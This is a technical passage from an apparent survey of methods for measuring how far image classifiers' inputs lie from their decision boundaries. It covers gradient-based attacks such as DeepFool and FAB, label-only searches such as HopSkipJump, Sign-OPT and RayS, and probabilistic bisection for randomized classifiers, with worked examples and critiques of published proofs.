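This keeps only the part of r that is parallel to w. The new length is the old length times the cosine of the angle between r and w, so the change can't get longer. If the boundary is a flat surface through the end point, the new point is the boundary point nearest the original input. In the example where DeepFool ended at (1, 1), the projection gives (0, 1). If the network predicts the original class at the new point, DeepFool continues from there, and otherwise the search ends.

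On the ellipse, projecting the change (0.2, 0.4) onto the gradient at (1.2, 0.9) gives (0.14, 0.42). The label is still different after this change, so SuperDeepFool stops at a distance of 0.443, hardly better than DeepFool's 0.447. But the boundary in the new direction is at a distance of 0.3496, which equals the shortest distance to the boundary to four digits. A bisection is still needed to shorten the change to that length.

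Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating the two operations on CIFAR10:

| Method | Median distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| One DeepFool step, then one projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| One DeepFool step, then three projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| Three DeepFool steps, then one projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the label changes, then one projection | 0.10 | 32 |

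They recommend the last version, which cuts the median distance by a third but needs 2.3 times as many gradients. Repeating the projection made the results worse, and they suspect that it undoes DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. That seems likely, since every projection shortens the change to the input without ensuring that the label stays changed. The gradient counts are best read as ratios, because nine rival gradients at each of three steps would already make 27 for DeepFool, not 14.

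The improvement was much larger on an MNIST network trained to withstand attacks. DeepFool's median distance there was 5.31 using 43 gradients, and it found no label change for 6.6% of the images. SuperDeepFool succeeded on every image, with a median distance of 1.37 using 52 gradients. ALMA, an attack based on Lagrange multipliers, reached 1.26 but needed 1,000 gradients.

SuperDeepFool's loop can also run forever. Take an input at (0, 0) and the lead

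f(a, b) = 2 − b − 2 min(a, 0.5)

which a small ReLU network can compute. DeepFool moves to (0.8, 0.4) and then to (0.8, 1), on the boundary, and its overshoot carries it across. The projection gives (0, 1), where the original class leads again. From there DeepFool moves to (0.4, 1.2), and the projection goes back to (0.8, 0.4), which starts the same round again. (The overshoot changes these numbers slightly but not the pattern.) The nearest boundary point is a corner at (0.5, 1), and the gradient on neither side of it points along the shortest path. An implementation should therefore limit the number of rounds and keep the closest changed-label point it has seen.

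### A convergence condition with mismatched units

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also state a condition under which DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary. They assume that there is a boundary point within a distance ε of the input, that the gradient's length is at least ζ within that distance, and that the gradient has Lipschitz constant β. Their proposition requires

ε < (ζ/β)²

Here ζ is in logits per unit of distance and β in logits per unit of distance squared, so ζ/β is a length. The condition compares a length with a squared length, so whether it holds depends on the units. If ζ/β is 0.1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε must be below 0.01. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255, ζ/β becomes 25.5 and the limit becomes 650, which is 2.55 on the original scale, even though DeepFool takes exactly the same steps in both cases.

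The appendix proof doesn't settle which condition they meant. It derives a shrinking factor of εβ²/ζ² per step, which matches the proposition, but then justifies convergence with βε/ζ² < 1, which is different again. A correct version of the central step is short. By Taylor's theorem, after a step of length s the remaining lead is at most βs²/2, and dividing by the smallest gradient length gives

next step ≤ (β / 2ζ) · s²

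So the steps shrink if the first is shorter than 2ζ/β, which compares a length with a length.

The steps must also stay where the bounds on the gradient hold, and the proof doesn't show that they do. In the ellipse example, a ball of radius 0.36 around the input contains a boundary point, but the first step has length 0.447 and leaves the ball.

Polyak and Tremba prove a theorem that covers both requirements. Let L be the gradient's Lipschitz constant and μ its smallest length within a distance ρ of the input, and let δ = L|f(x)|/(2μ²). Newton's method converges to a boundary point if δ < 1 and

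(2μ/L)(δ + δ² + δ⁴ + δ⁸ + …) ≤ ρ

The left side bounds the total length of all the steps. On the ellipse, where L = 8, the theorem applies to the input (1.1, 0.8), which is about 0.03 from the boundary. It does not apply to (1, 0.5) for any ρ, because a ball large enough to contain the first step also contains points where the gradient is too short.

For inputs further away, Polyak and Tremba multiply the step by μ²/(L|f|) whenever this factor is below 1. If the bounds hold everywhere, this damped method converges from any starting point. But the ratio μ/L is similar to K in the previous section and is also impossible to compute for a large network. The theorem also describes steps that continue on both sides of the boundary, whereas DeepFool stops at the first label change.

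### FAB and its final search

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack deals with DeepFool's drift during the search. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) project the current point onto the linear approximation of the boundary, as DeepFool does, and also project the original input onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, with at most 10% of the weight on the original input's projection in their MNIST and CIFAR10 experiments. In the example where DeepFool ended at (1, 1), this gives (0.9, 1), before a small extrapolation.

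FAB also continues after the label changes. It moves a tenth of the way back towards the input and starts the next step from there, so it can find several label changes and keep the closest. It accounts for the valid range of pixel values in the projection itself, whereas DeepFool projects first and then clips the values to that range.

These changes greatly improved the attack. Croce and Hein measured the share of images that stayed correctly classified under perturbations up to a given length, using six MNIST and CIFAR10 networks and five lengths for each. In the worst case, DeepFool's share was 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack's. FAB's share, with 100 random restarts, was never more than 1.6 points higher than the best.

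After its last iteration, FAB runs a one-dimensional search between the input and the closest point it has found with a changed label. The search takes three forward passes and uses false position, which applies the secant formula to the ends of a bracket. If the original class leads by u at the input and the rival leads by v at the far end, the next trial point is v/(u + v) of the way from the far end back to the input. The formula printed in the paper has a sign error that makes the denominator v − u. With DeepFool's end point on the ellipse, u = 2 and v = 0.68, so the correct formula moves the trial point back to 0.334, while the printed one moves it out to 0.678.

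Even the correct formula can fail to improve the result. On the ellipse, its three trial points are 0.334, 0.352 and 0.3526. The last is within 0.0001 of the crossing, but the network predicts the original class at all three. The closest point with a changed label is therefore still the one at 0.447, whereas three bisections would have found one at 0.391. This happens whenever g is concave, because the straight line between the ends of the bracket then lies below g and reaches zero before g does. As with Dekker's method, one more pass at a point slightly beyond the last trial point would fix this.

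The defect seems to matter little in FAB itself, whose iterations usually end close to the boundary. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added their own line search to FAB, the distances it found on four CIFAR10 networks stayed the same to two decimal places.

Like DeepFool, the standard version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at each step. For classifiers with many classes, Croce and Hein propose fixing the rival class in advance, though the label may still change to any class. They start with the runner-up and use the next most likely classes in later restarts. With the rival fixed, each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, about 3F, regardless of the number of classes.

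### DeepFool's step in later work

Researchers have also used DeepFool's distance as if it were the boundary distance. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues tracked its average during training in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and found that the boundary moves closer to the images. If DeepFool overestimated every distance by 20%, this conclusion would still hold, but an overestimate that changes as the network trains could distort the trend. Bisecting after each DeepFool run would have removed part of that uncertainty with about ten forward passes per image.

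More recent methods often search over the allowed length of the change instead of the distance along a ray. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) attacks a target model without access to its gradients by computing changes on another model. It doubles the allowed length until a change also fools the target, then bisects between the last length that failed and the first that worked. Each trial requires a complete attack on the other model plus one query to the target.

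This kind of bisection has a weaker guarantee than bisection on a ray. Each allowed length produces a change in a new direction, so the attack may succeed at a short length even though it failed at a longer one, and the search may discard the better half. The length of the change it returns is still an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Bisecting the line from the input to the changed input could shorten the change further, with one query per halving and without another attack.

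In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine several minimum-distance attacks and keep the shortest change that any of them finds for each image, as Brau and colleagues did for their reference distances. Their pool does not include DeepFool, SuperDeepFool or FAB, but their new attack, APGDmin, uses the length of DeepFool's step, a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, as its initial search radius. It then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure, while continuing to update the direction.

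Other recent work changes the purpose of the search or the measure of distance. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a defence that runs DeepFool on an already manipulated input. Such an input often lies just across the boundary from its correct class, so the nearest other class is a reasonable guess at the original label. *MiniFool* (2025) measures changes to scientific data relative to the measurement uncertainty of each value. It minimizes a weighted sum of this distance and the gap to a target score, which takes more computation than many other attacks. DeepFool could use the same distance without a general minimizer. Dividing each coordinate by its uncertainty σⱼ restores the ordinary problem, and the step in coordinate j becomes proportional to σⱼ² times the j-th component of the gradient.

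## Estimating distance from labels alone: bisection and ways to avoid repeating it

DeepFool and its successors need gradients, but some models return only the predicted class for each input an evaluator submits (a *query*). With this label-only access, a query on a ray shows only whether the label has changed. This rules out Newton's method, which needs the slope of g, and the secant method and ITP, which need its value. Bisection still works because it uses only the sign of g. It takes ⌈log₂(w/τ)⌉ queries, one per step, to shrink a bracket of width w to a tolerance τ.

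One bisection takes only about ten to thirty queries, but the evaluator has to try many directions. The main way to save queries is therefore to avoid running a new bisection for each direction.

### Finding a bracket without scores

If the evaluator already has an input of another class, the line segment from x to that input is a bracket. With a width of 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, bisection needs 14 queries. Doubling the width adds only one query. But a longer bracket is more likely to contain several crossings, and bisection may converge to a distant one.

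Without such an input, the evaluator can step outward from the starting point. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, which introduced the OPT method, tests the distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes, then bisects the last interval. If the label first differs at the n-th test, the search takes n + ⌈log₂(α/τ)⌉ queries.

On network A, the label differs from the one at the starting point between 0.9375 and 1.5625 and again after 5.5. Testing in steps of 0.5 finds a changed label at the second test, and six halvings then shrink the bracket [0.5, 1] to a width below 0.01, which makes eight queries in total. Steps of 0.8 skip the narrow band between the tests at 0.8 and 1.6, and find a changed label only at 5.6. Any step shorter than the band's width of 0.625 cannot skip it, but an evaluator doesn't know this width in advance. Doubling the distance at each test takes fewer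 queries to go far, but it can skip wider bands.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) uses expansion and bisection on tabular data, such as records of bank customers. The method applies random changes of growing size to x until the label changes, then bisects between the last unchanged record and the first changed one. These two records generally lie in different directions from x, so the line between them is not a ray from x. Bisection still finds a boundary point, but the evaluator has to compute its distance from x separately. The method then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value, using up to a set limit of K queries per feature. With many features, this takes far more queries than the bisection.

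### HopSkipJump

A good ray usually follows the input gradient, which labels do not reveal directly. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate its direction from labels around a boundary point. The search starts from a mixture of x and random noise, with enough noise to change the label. Round t then has three steps:

1. Bisect the line between x and the current changed-label point, and keep the far end of the final bracket, x_t.
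2. Query x_t + δu for about 100√t random unit vectors u. Add up these vectors, with a plus sign if the label at that point is changed and a minus sign if it is the original one.
3. Move from x_t in the direction of the sum. The first step length to try is the distance from x to x_t divided by √t, and the search halves it until the new point has a changed label.

The sum approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary because the vectors' components along the boundary tend to cancel. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the original class leads by 6 − 3a − 4b, and the ray along the first axis crosses the boundary at (2, 0). Suppose the four vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The label changes for the first and third, so the signed sum is (2, 2). It points along (0.71, 0.71), close to the true perpendicular, (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 2 from (2, 0)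 in the estimated direction leads to (3.41, 1.41), and bisecting the line from there back to the input gives a crossing at distance 1.39, down from 2. Another round with the same four vectors gives 1.29, and the shortest possible distance is 1.2.

If the labels are unevenly split, Chen and colleagues subtract the average sign from each sign before adding, which reduces the random error. They also prove that with exact gradients the search converges to a point where the ray meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but points further away can have it too. The proof covers step lengths proportional to t^(−s) with s strictly between 1/2 and 1, so it doesn't cover the algorithm's own choice of s = 1/2.

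### Why the tolerance shrinks with image size

The estimate in step 2 works only if both labels appear among the queries. If x_t is too far past the boundary, every nearby point has the changed label, so the queries give no information about direction.

Two effects determine how close x_t has to be when the input has d coordinates. First, δ must be small enough for the boundary to look flat. The bound that Chen and colleagues prove on the estimate's systematic error grows with (δd)², so they make δ proportional to 1/d. Second, a random unit vector in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction. A query at distance δ from x_t therefore moves only about δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, and x_t has to be at least that close. Multiplying the two factors gives the tolerance, as a fraction of the starting bracket:

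θ = d^(−3/2)

If the evaluator measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, the tolerance is d⁻², because a change of θ in every coordinate has Euclidean length θ√d. Bisection needs ⌈log₂(1/θ)⌉ queries:

| Image | Coordinates | Queries, Euclidean distance | Queries, largest coordinate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 15 | 20 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 18 | 24 |
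| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 26 | 35 |

The query count grows with the logarithm of d. The third image has 49 times as many coordinates as the second but takes only eight more queries in the Euclidean case.

For the largest image, the last few of these queries are probably wasted, because 32-bit pixel values cannot represent such small changes.

Gradient estimates use most of the queries. A budget of 25,000 queries allows about 49 rounds on a 224 × 224 image, and bisection uses about 1,300 of those queries, or 5%. Its share of the running time can be much larger, because its queries must run one after another, while each round's gradient queries can run as one batch.

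These budgets strongly affect the measured distance. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, HopSkipJump found a median distance of 9.75 for a ResNet-50 network after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 queries would have reported more than eleven times the distance found with 20,000. Chen and colleagues note that the search had still not converged after 25,000.

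### One query in place of a bisection

OPT instead minimizes the crossing distance D(ν) over directions ν. To estimate how D changes, it adds a random vector u, scaled by 0.005, to the direction and measures D again. It averages the results for 20 such vectors. Each measurement starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until it brackets the boundary, and then bisects that interval.

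The bisection has to be precise because the estimate subtracts two nearly equal distances. If D is about 2, the bracket is 0.02 wide, and a tolerance of 0.0001 takes eight halvings. Finding the bracket takes at least two more queries, so each distance takes at least ten and one gradient estimate takes about 200. The 1% steps are efficient only if the crossing has barely moved, since reaching one twice as far away would take 70 steps.

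*Sign-OPT* replaces each of these bisections with a single query. Let r be the known crossing distance in the current direction. The evaluator checks whether a new direction is better by testing the point at distance r along it. If the label there differs from the original, the new ray crosses the boundary at or before r, because the point at distance zero has the original label. The method records only whether each direction passed this test, then adds up the random vectors, each with a sign set by its result. It uses 200 vectors, so it tests ten times as many directions as OPT for about the same number of queries. It runs a full bisection only after updating the direction and during the search for a step length.

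This is close to HopSkipJump's estimate, except that the test points all lie at distance r from x instead of around the boundary point. The precision of r matters for the same reason. If r is too far beyond the true crossing, every slightly altered direction passes the test.

*Sign-OPT* reports a mean distance of 2.99 on ImageNet after 30,000 queries, against 16.77 for OPT. After 160,000 queries, the means were 1.21 and 4.27. On CIFAR10, Sign-OPT reached 0.13 after 12,000 queries and OPT reached 0.33. The paper also gives a CIFAR10 mean of 0.25 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has full access to gradients. However, the earlier OPT paper reports 0.10 for the same attack on the same network design, after tuning the penalty weight for each image. Labels alone may therefore seem to give a tighter upper bound than gradients in *Sign-OPT* because the gradient attack was weakly tuned.

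### When the test rejects a better direction

The label can change and change back before distance r, so an unchanged label at r does not rule out an earlier crossing. On network A, the first crossing is at 0.9375, but the label at r = 2 is the original one. The test would reject this direction even though its first crossing is at less than half the known distance.

The error can only make the evaluator miss an improvement. The evaluator still has a point with a changed label at the old distance, so the upper bound remains valid. The error is probably rarer in Sign-OPT than in methods that change direction by large amounts, because each new direction in Sign-OPT differs only slightly from one with a known crossing.

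One such method, *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate and considers only directions that move every coordinate up or down by the same amount. If the boundary is flat, the nearest boundary point by this measure lies in such a direction. For example, with the lead 6 − 3a − 4b, moving both coordinates up by 6/7 reaches the boundary.

RayS starts with a direction that increases every coordinate. It flips the signs in one half of the coordinates, then the other, and continues with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. For each new direction, it makes one query at the best known distance r. If the label is unchanged, it drops the direction. Otherwise, it bisects [0, r] and keeps the new direction and distance. If a bisection takes ten queries and one direction in 20 changes the label at r, RayS uses an average of 1.5 queries per direction instead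 of ten.

Chen and Gu write that the distance in a rejected direction "can only be worse" than the current one, which is false for a ray like network A's. The same problem affects their theorem about the basic version of RayS, which flips one coordinate at a time. According to the theorem, this version ends at a local optimum, where no single flip would shorten the distance. The proof assumes that the search detects any shorter distance, but the one-query test can miss one. The theorem holds if no ray crosses the boundary more than once.

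Despite this, RayS was useful for checking networks whose gradients were misleading. Chen and Gu tested it on five CIFAR10 networks trained to resist attacks, allowing up to 40,000 queries per image. Under projected gradient descent with 100 steps, a network trained by adversarial interpolation still classified 75.3% of images correctly, the highest share of the five, while one with standard adversarial training had the lowest, 50.6%. Under RayS, the interpolation network's share fell to 46.9%, below the 54.0% for the network with standard adversarial training. The mean distance RayS found was also smaller for the interpolation network, at 0.031 compared with 0.038. An evaluator with full access to a model may therefore still want to run a label-only search as a check.

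The comparisons with HopSkipJump are less convincing. Chen and Gu report that RayS found a label change within 0.05 for 99.8% of images on an ImageNet ResNet-50, and HopSkipJump for only 19.9%, with up to 10,000 queries each. But in HopSkipJump's own paper, the median distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so it must have found a change within 0.05 for at least half of the images. The choice of images can't explain such a large difference, but Chen and Gu may have used less suitable settings for HopSkipJump.

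### Comparing two directions at once

RayS still needs a bisection whenever a direction passes the test. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later method, ADBA, avoids most of these bisections. ADBA makes two new directions by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately, then tests both at distance r. If only one passes, ADBA takes it. If both pass, ADBA tests them at shorter and shorter distances until the label reverts in one of them or ADBA reaches a limit, such as eight steps.

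Suppose these distances are chosen by bisection, r is 1, and the two rays cross the boundary at 0.30 and 0.34. Both labels are changed at 0.5, neither at 0.25 and both at 0.375. At 0.3125 only the first is changed, so the first direction is better. This takes eight queries, while bisecting both rays to a tolerance of 0.001 would take 20. If the crossings are almost equal, the comparison takes longer, but the choice then hardly matters, so a step limit does little harm. The changed label at 0.3125 also gives a valid upper bound, which the evaluator can tighten by bisecting once at the end of the whole search.

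Liu and colleagues make three changes. They choose the starting direction from the frequency content of the image, which requires no queries. On a ResNet-50, the mean distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting direction and 0.518 for RayS's. They also keep neighbouring pixels with the same sign together when forming blocks, which reduces about 150,000 coordinates to 6,000 to 20,000 groups. Finally, if only one direction in a pair passes, they compare it with an earlier direction that also passed alone.

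They measured how many queries each method needed to find a label change within 0.05 on 200 ImageNet images. With a limit of 5,000 queries, all three methods succeeded on every image:

| Method | Success within 100 queries | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 25.0% | 522 | 263 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 249 | 102 |
| Liu and colleagues | 66.0% | 180 | 39 |

The means and medians come from the runs with the 5,000-query limit, where every method succeeded on every image, so they are comparable. With tighter limits, these averages cover only the successes, so a method that fails on difficult images can appear faster.

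The new starting direction and the new grouping seem to depend on each other. On a vision transformer with a limit of 500 queries, the success rate was 75.5% with either one alone and 85.5% with both, probably because a starting direction that moves every pixel up has no pattern of signs for the grouping to preserve. The gains were smaller on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where RayS succeeded on 44.5% of images within 1,000 queries, ADBA on 45.0% and the new method on 48.5%.

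These experiments stop at the first label change within 0.05, so they show only that the distance is at most 0.05. To get the smallest distance each method can find, an evaluator has to continue the search.

### Faster updates to the direction

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, keep Sign-OPT's one-query test but change how the search uses the results. Their method, ARS-OPT, maintains a current direction and a second vector, called *momentum*, that accumulates past updates. It runs the tests at a weighted average of the two, so each estimate describes a direction the search is already heading towards. It also measures the crossing distance after a small move along the combined estimate to find how steeply the distance changes, which adds another bisection per round.

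Xu and colleagues prove that for an idealized version, the excess over the minimum distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the crossing distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction vector. But the distance doesn't depend on the vector's length, and such a function can be convex only if it is constant. In the two-coordinate example, the vectors (99, 0) and (0, 1) give crossing distances of 2 and 1.5. If the function were convex, the distance at their midpoint, (49.5, 0.5), would be at most 1.75, but it is 1.97. The faster rate therefore motivates the method, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

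Momentum alone gave mixed results. After 10,000 queries on ImageNet, the mean distance on a Swin Transformer was 7.21 with ARS-OPT and 9.90 with Sign-OPT. On the convolutional network Inception-v4, ARS-OPT was slightly worse, at 9.30 against 8.79. Drawing the random vectors from the smaller space of 56 × 56 colour images helped much more, reducing ARS-OPT's mean distance to 3.99 on the Swin Transformer and 3.92 on Inception-v4.

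A variant called PARS-OPT also uses gradients from other models that the evaluator can run freely. The query counts exclude passes through those models. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the mean distance after 10,000 queries was 35.71 with Sign-OPT, 24.02 with ARS-OPT and 8.38 with PARS-OPT using two other models. Each distance is an upper bound, so an evaluator using only Sign-OPT would have overestimated CLIP's mean boundary distance by a factor of at least four.

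## Bisection when the classifier's answer is random

The label-only searches above assume that a classifier always gives the same input the same label, but some classifiers don't. A Bayesian neural network samples new weights for each query, and some defences against attacks add noise to the input, crop it at random or switch off random units of the network (*dropout*). Close to the boundary, such a classifier may give an input its original label on one query and a different label on the next. Ordinary bisection can then end far from the boundary, and searches that tolerate wrong answers need many more queries.

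### Where the crossing is

Let P(t) be the probability that a query at distance t returns the original label. The crossing is now the distance at which P falls to one half. With two classes, this is where the rival becomes the more common label. With more classes, the original label can still be the most common after P falls below one half. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) therefore evaluate their attack by the distance to the point where the original class and the rival are equally likely.

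Noise can also remove a crossing. On network A, the rival leads in a narrow band from 0.9375 to 1.5625 and again after 5.5. Suppose the classifier adds Gaussian noise to t before each evaluation. At the centre of the band, the rival wins only if the noise moves t by less than 0.3125, which has a probability above one half only if the noise's standard deviation is below about 0.46. With more noise, P never falls to one half in the band, and the first crossing is near 5.5. The measured distance is therefore the randomized classifier's, and it may be very different from the distance for the network inside it.

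### What one wrong answer does

An answer is correct if it is the original label before the crossing or a different label after it, and p is the probability of a correct answer.

Suppose the bracket is [0, 1] and the crossing is at 0.3. The first midpoint, 0.5, is beyond the crossing, but the classifier happens to return the original label. Bisection then discards [0, 0.5], which contains the crossing, and never queries that half again. Even if all later answers are correct, they only move the far end down towards 0.5, so the search returns about 0.5. A finer tolerance can't bring the result below 0.5.

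The opposite mistake is worse for a robustness measurement. If the crossing is at 0.7 and the classifier returns a different label at 0.5, bisection keeps [0, 0.5] and reports 0.5, which is less than the true distance. The far end of the bracket is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, because a single changed label from a random classifier is weak evidence of a crossing.

If each answer has a 95% chance of being correct, ten halvings all go right only 60% of the time. If the chance is 60%, they all go right only 0.6% of the time. A mistake in the last few steps does little harm, since the bracket is already narrow, but an early one can ruin the estimate.

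### The cost of majority voting

The obvious remedy is to query each midpoint m times and use the more common answer. The majority is wrong if the share of correct answers, which is p on average, comes out at one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, use for a related test, limits the probability of this to

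exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

To keep it below a permitted error δ, the evaluator needs

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

With p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.996/0.02, or about 150 queries at a single point. This is conservative, since an exact binomial calculation gives fewer than 70.

But a 5% chance of error at each point gives a 40% chance of choosing the wrong half at least once in ten halvings. To keep the total error to 5%, the search can allow only 0.5% at each point. By the bound, that takes 265 queries per point and 2,650 in all (about 1,600 by the exact calculation), compared with ten in all for a deterministic classifier.

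This still assumes that p stays at 0.6. If P is continuous, p falls to one half as the search nears the crossing, because the crossing is defined as the point where P equals one half. Suppose p exceeds one half by exactly the distance to the crossing, so that it is 0.6 at a distance of 0.1. Then the bound is 150 queries at a distance of 0.1, 600 at 0.05 and 2,400 at 0.025. The number of queries quadruples each time the distance halves, so it grows without limit as the search nears the crossing.

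A tolerance limits the number of queries needed per point, because a wrong answer within the tolerance hardly matters. With a tolerance of 0.01, the evaluator can stop at about 15,000 queries per point. However, the evaluator usually doesn't know p and so can't tell how many queries a given midpoint needs.

Frazier and colleagues solve this with a *test of power one*. The evaluator keeps a running total at the midpoint, adding 1 for each original label and subtracting 1 for each other label, and stops once the total after m queries is at least

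√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

away from zero. The sign of the total then gives the direction, and it is wrong with probability at most γ/2. With γ = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the total drifts by 0.2 per query and reaches the threshold after roughly 420 queries. That is nearly three times the 150 above, but the evaluator didn't have to know p. Exactly at the crossing, the test has at least a 90% chance of never stopping.

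### Probabilistic bisection

Majority voting spends many queries on making each answer nearly certain, because bisection can't undo a mistake. *Probabilistic bisection* accepts uncertain answers and never discards any part of the bracket. It works as follows when p is known:

1. Start with a prior, a probability density for the crossing's position. Without other information, this is uniform over the bracket.
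2. Query the median, the point with half of the probability on either side.
3. Multiply the density by 2p on the side that the answer favours and by 2(1 − p) on the other side.
4. Repeat until an interval holding, say, 95% of the probability is narrower than the tolerance.

The factors in step 3 come from Bayes' rule. If the crossing is on the favoured side, this answer had probability p. Its average probability over both sides was ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, because the query was at the median. Dividing p by ½ gives 2p. If p = 1, the update rules out one side and the method is ordinary bisection.

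In the earlier example, the crossing is at 0.3 in the bracket [0, 1], p = 0.8, and the first answer is wrong. The classifier returns the original label at 0.5, which makes the outer half more likely to contain the crossing. The probability density rises from 1 to 1.6 there and falls to 0.4 in the inner half. The inner half now has a probability of 0.2, and reaching the median takes another 0.3 from the outer half, so the median is 0.5 + 0.3/1.6 = 0.6875.

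The query at 0.6875 gives a changed label, which is correct. The update multiplies the density by 1.6 below 0.6875 and by 0.4 above it:

| Interval | Density after one answer | Density after two answers | Probability after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 to 0.6875 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.6875 to 1 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

The new median is 0.5 + 0.18/2.56 ≈ 0.570. If the label is changed there too, the inner half's probability rises to 0.512 and the next query is at 0.488. Two correct answers have returned the search to the half that ordinary bisection would have permanently discarded.

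Querying the median makes both answers equally likely, so the evaluator learns as much as possible from the query. *Twenty Questions with Noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) shows that a generalization of this rule is optimal for reducing the expected entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the target's position, and that a rule that is best for the next query is also best over the whole search.

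The stopping rule in step 4 relies on the prior. In *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding*, Waeber, Frazier and Henderson construct an interval that is valid without relying on it. Each correct answer multiplies the density at the true crossing by 2p, so the density there grows at a predictable rate. Positions where the density is well below what that rate predicts are unlikely to be the crossing and can be ruled out. The smallest interval containing all the other positions includes the crossing with at least the chosen probability, wherever the crossing is. An evaluator can report the interval's far end as an upper bound with, for example, 95% confidence. This guarantee applies when the number of queries is fixed in advance, and stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough weakens it.

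### How fast it converges

Horstein proposed the method in 1963 for sending a message over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrives. Shayevitz and Feder (2009) write in *Optimal Feedback Communication via Posterior Matching* that his analysis of its speed is widely considered non-rigorous. They proved his conjecture that the method reaches the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which any method can send information reliably. Their result requires each answer to be wrong independently of the others, with the same probability everywhere.

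The capacity is 1 − H(p) bits per query, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Halving the interval takes one bit. At p = 0.95 the capacity is 0.71 bits, so halving the interval takes about 1.4 queries. At p = 0.6 the capacity is only 0.029 bits, so it takes about 34.

Waeber and colleagues proved in 2013 that the expected distance between the median and the crossing shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, again for a p that is known and the same everywhere. *Causal Posterior Matching and its Applications* (2020) notes that their bound on the error probability becomes trivial at rates far below capacity. The more recent *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* also proves an exponential rate, though it describes the rate as having been unclear until then, despite the 2013 result. Its new contribution seems to be the method of proof, which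 follows the queries themselves and shows that they oscillate around the crossing while steadily getting closer.

A constant p is realistic if a classifier flips a fixed share of its labels at random. P then jumps at the crossing, and answers just beside it are as reliable as answers far away. With input noise or dropout, P is usually continuous, so p is not constant.

Frazier and colleagues extended the method to this case by running a test of power one at each median and treating its result as a single answer. They assume that there is only one crossing and that p is above one half everywhere else. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of medians tested, but each test takes more queries than the last. After T queries in total, the error of a weighted average of the medians is at most of order T^(−1/2 + ε) for any small ε > 0, provided that p rises at least linearly with distance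 from the crossing. The average gives more weight to medians with long tests, since these are probably close to the crossing.

At such a rate, one more decimal digit takes at least a hundred times as many queries, whereas ordinary bisection on a deterministic classifier needs only three or four extra queries. The classical alternative, the Robbins–Monro method, is slightly faster in the limit, with an error of order T^(−1/2) after T queries. It moves outward when the classifier returns the original label and inward when it returns a different one, in steps that shrink over time, but it can be slow if the step sizes are badly chosen.

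*The Root Finding Problem Revisited* (Yu, Banerjee and Ritov, 2025) presents a bisection method that adapts to whether P jumps at the crossing or is continuous. If P jumps, the method's error shrinks exponentially, while that of Robbins–Monro shrinks only as 1/T. If P is continuous, the method achieves the best possible rate, even where the slope is so small that Robbins–Monro slows down.

These rates describe the limit of a long search. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, worked out the constants for searches of practical length. They divide the bracket into n positions and accept any position where P is within a chosen margin of one half, which avoids the endless tests near the crossing. Their method uses most of its queries for probabilistic bisection, then retests some of the positions it visited. With a margin of 0.1, it needed fewer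 queries than majority voting when n was about 1,000 or more, and fewer by a factor of 2.3 at n = 10⁹. A boundary search with a bracket of 7 and a tolerance of 0.01 has only 700 positions, so the saving may be small.

Gretta and Price also found that two algorithms published by Karp and Kleinberg in 2007 need more queries than majority voting at every practical value of n, although in theory their query counts grow more slowly with n. The saving over majority voting is larger if the evaluator knows that p is the same everywhere. For finding one of 1,024 positions at p = 0.6 with a 5% chance of error, a formula that Gretta and Price attribute to Burnashev and Zigangirov gives an average of about 513 queries, compared with 1,600 or more for majority voting.

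### PopSkipJump

PopSkipJump adapts HopSkipJump, which alternates bisection with estimates of the boundary's direction, to random classifiers. It replaces the bisection with a probabilistic search that also learns how noisy the answers are. With t measured as a fraction of the bracket, it assumes that

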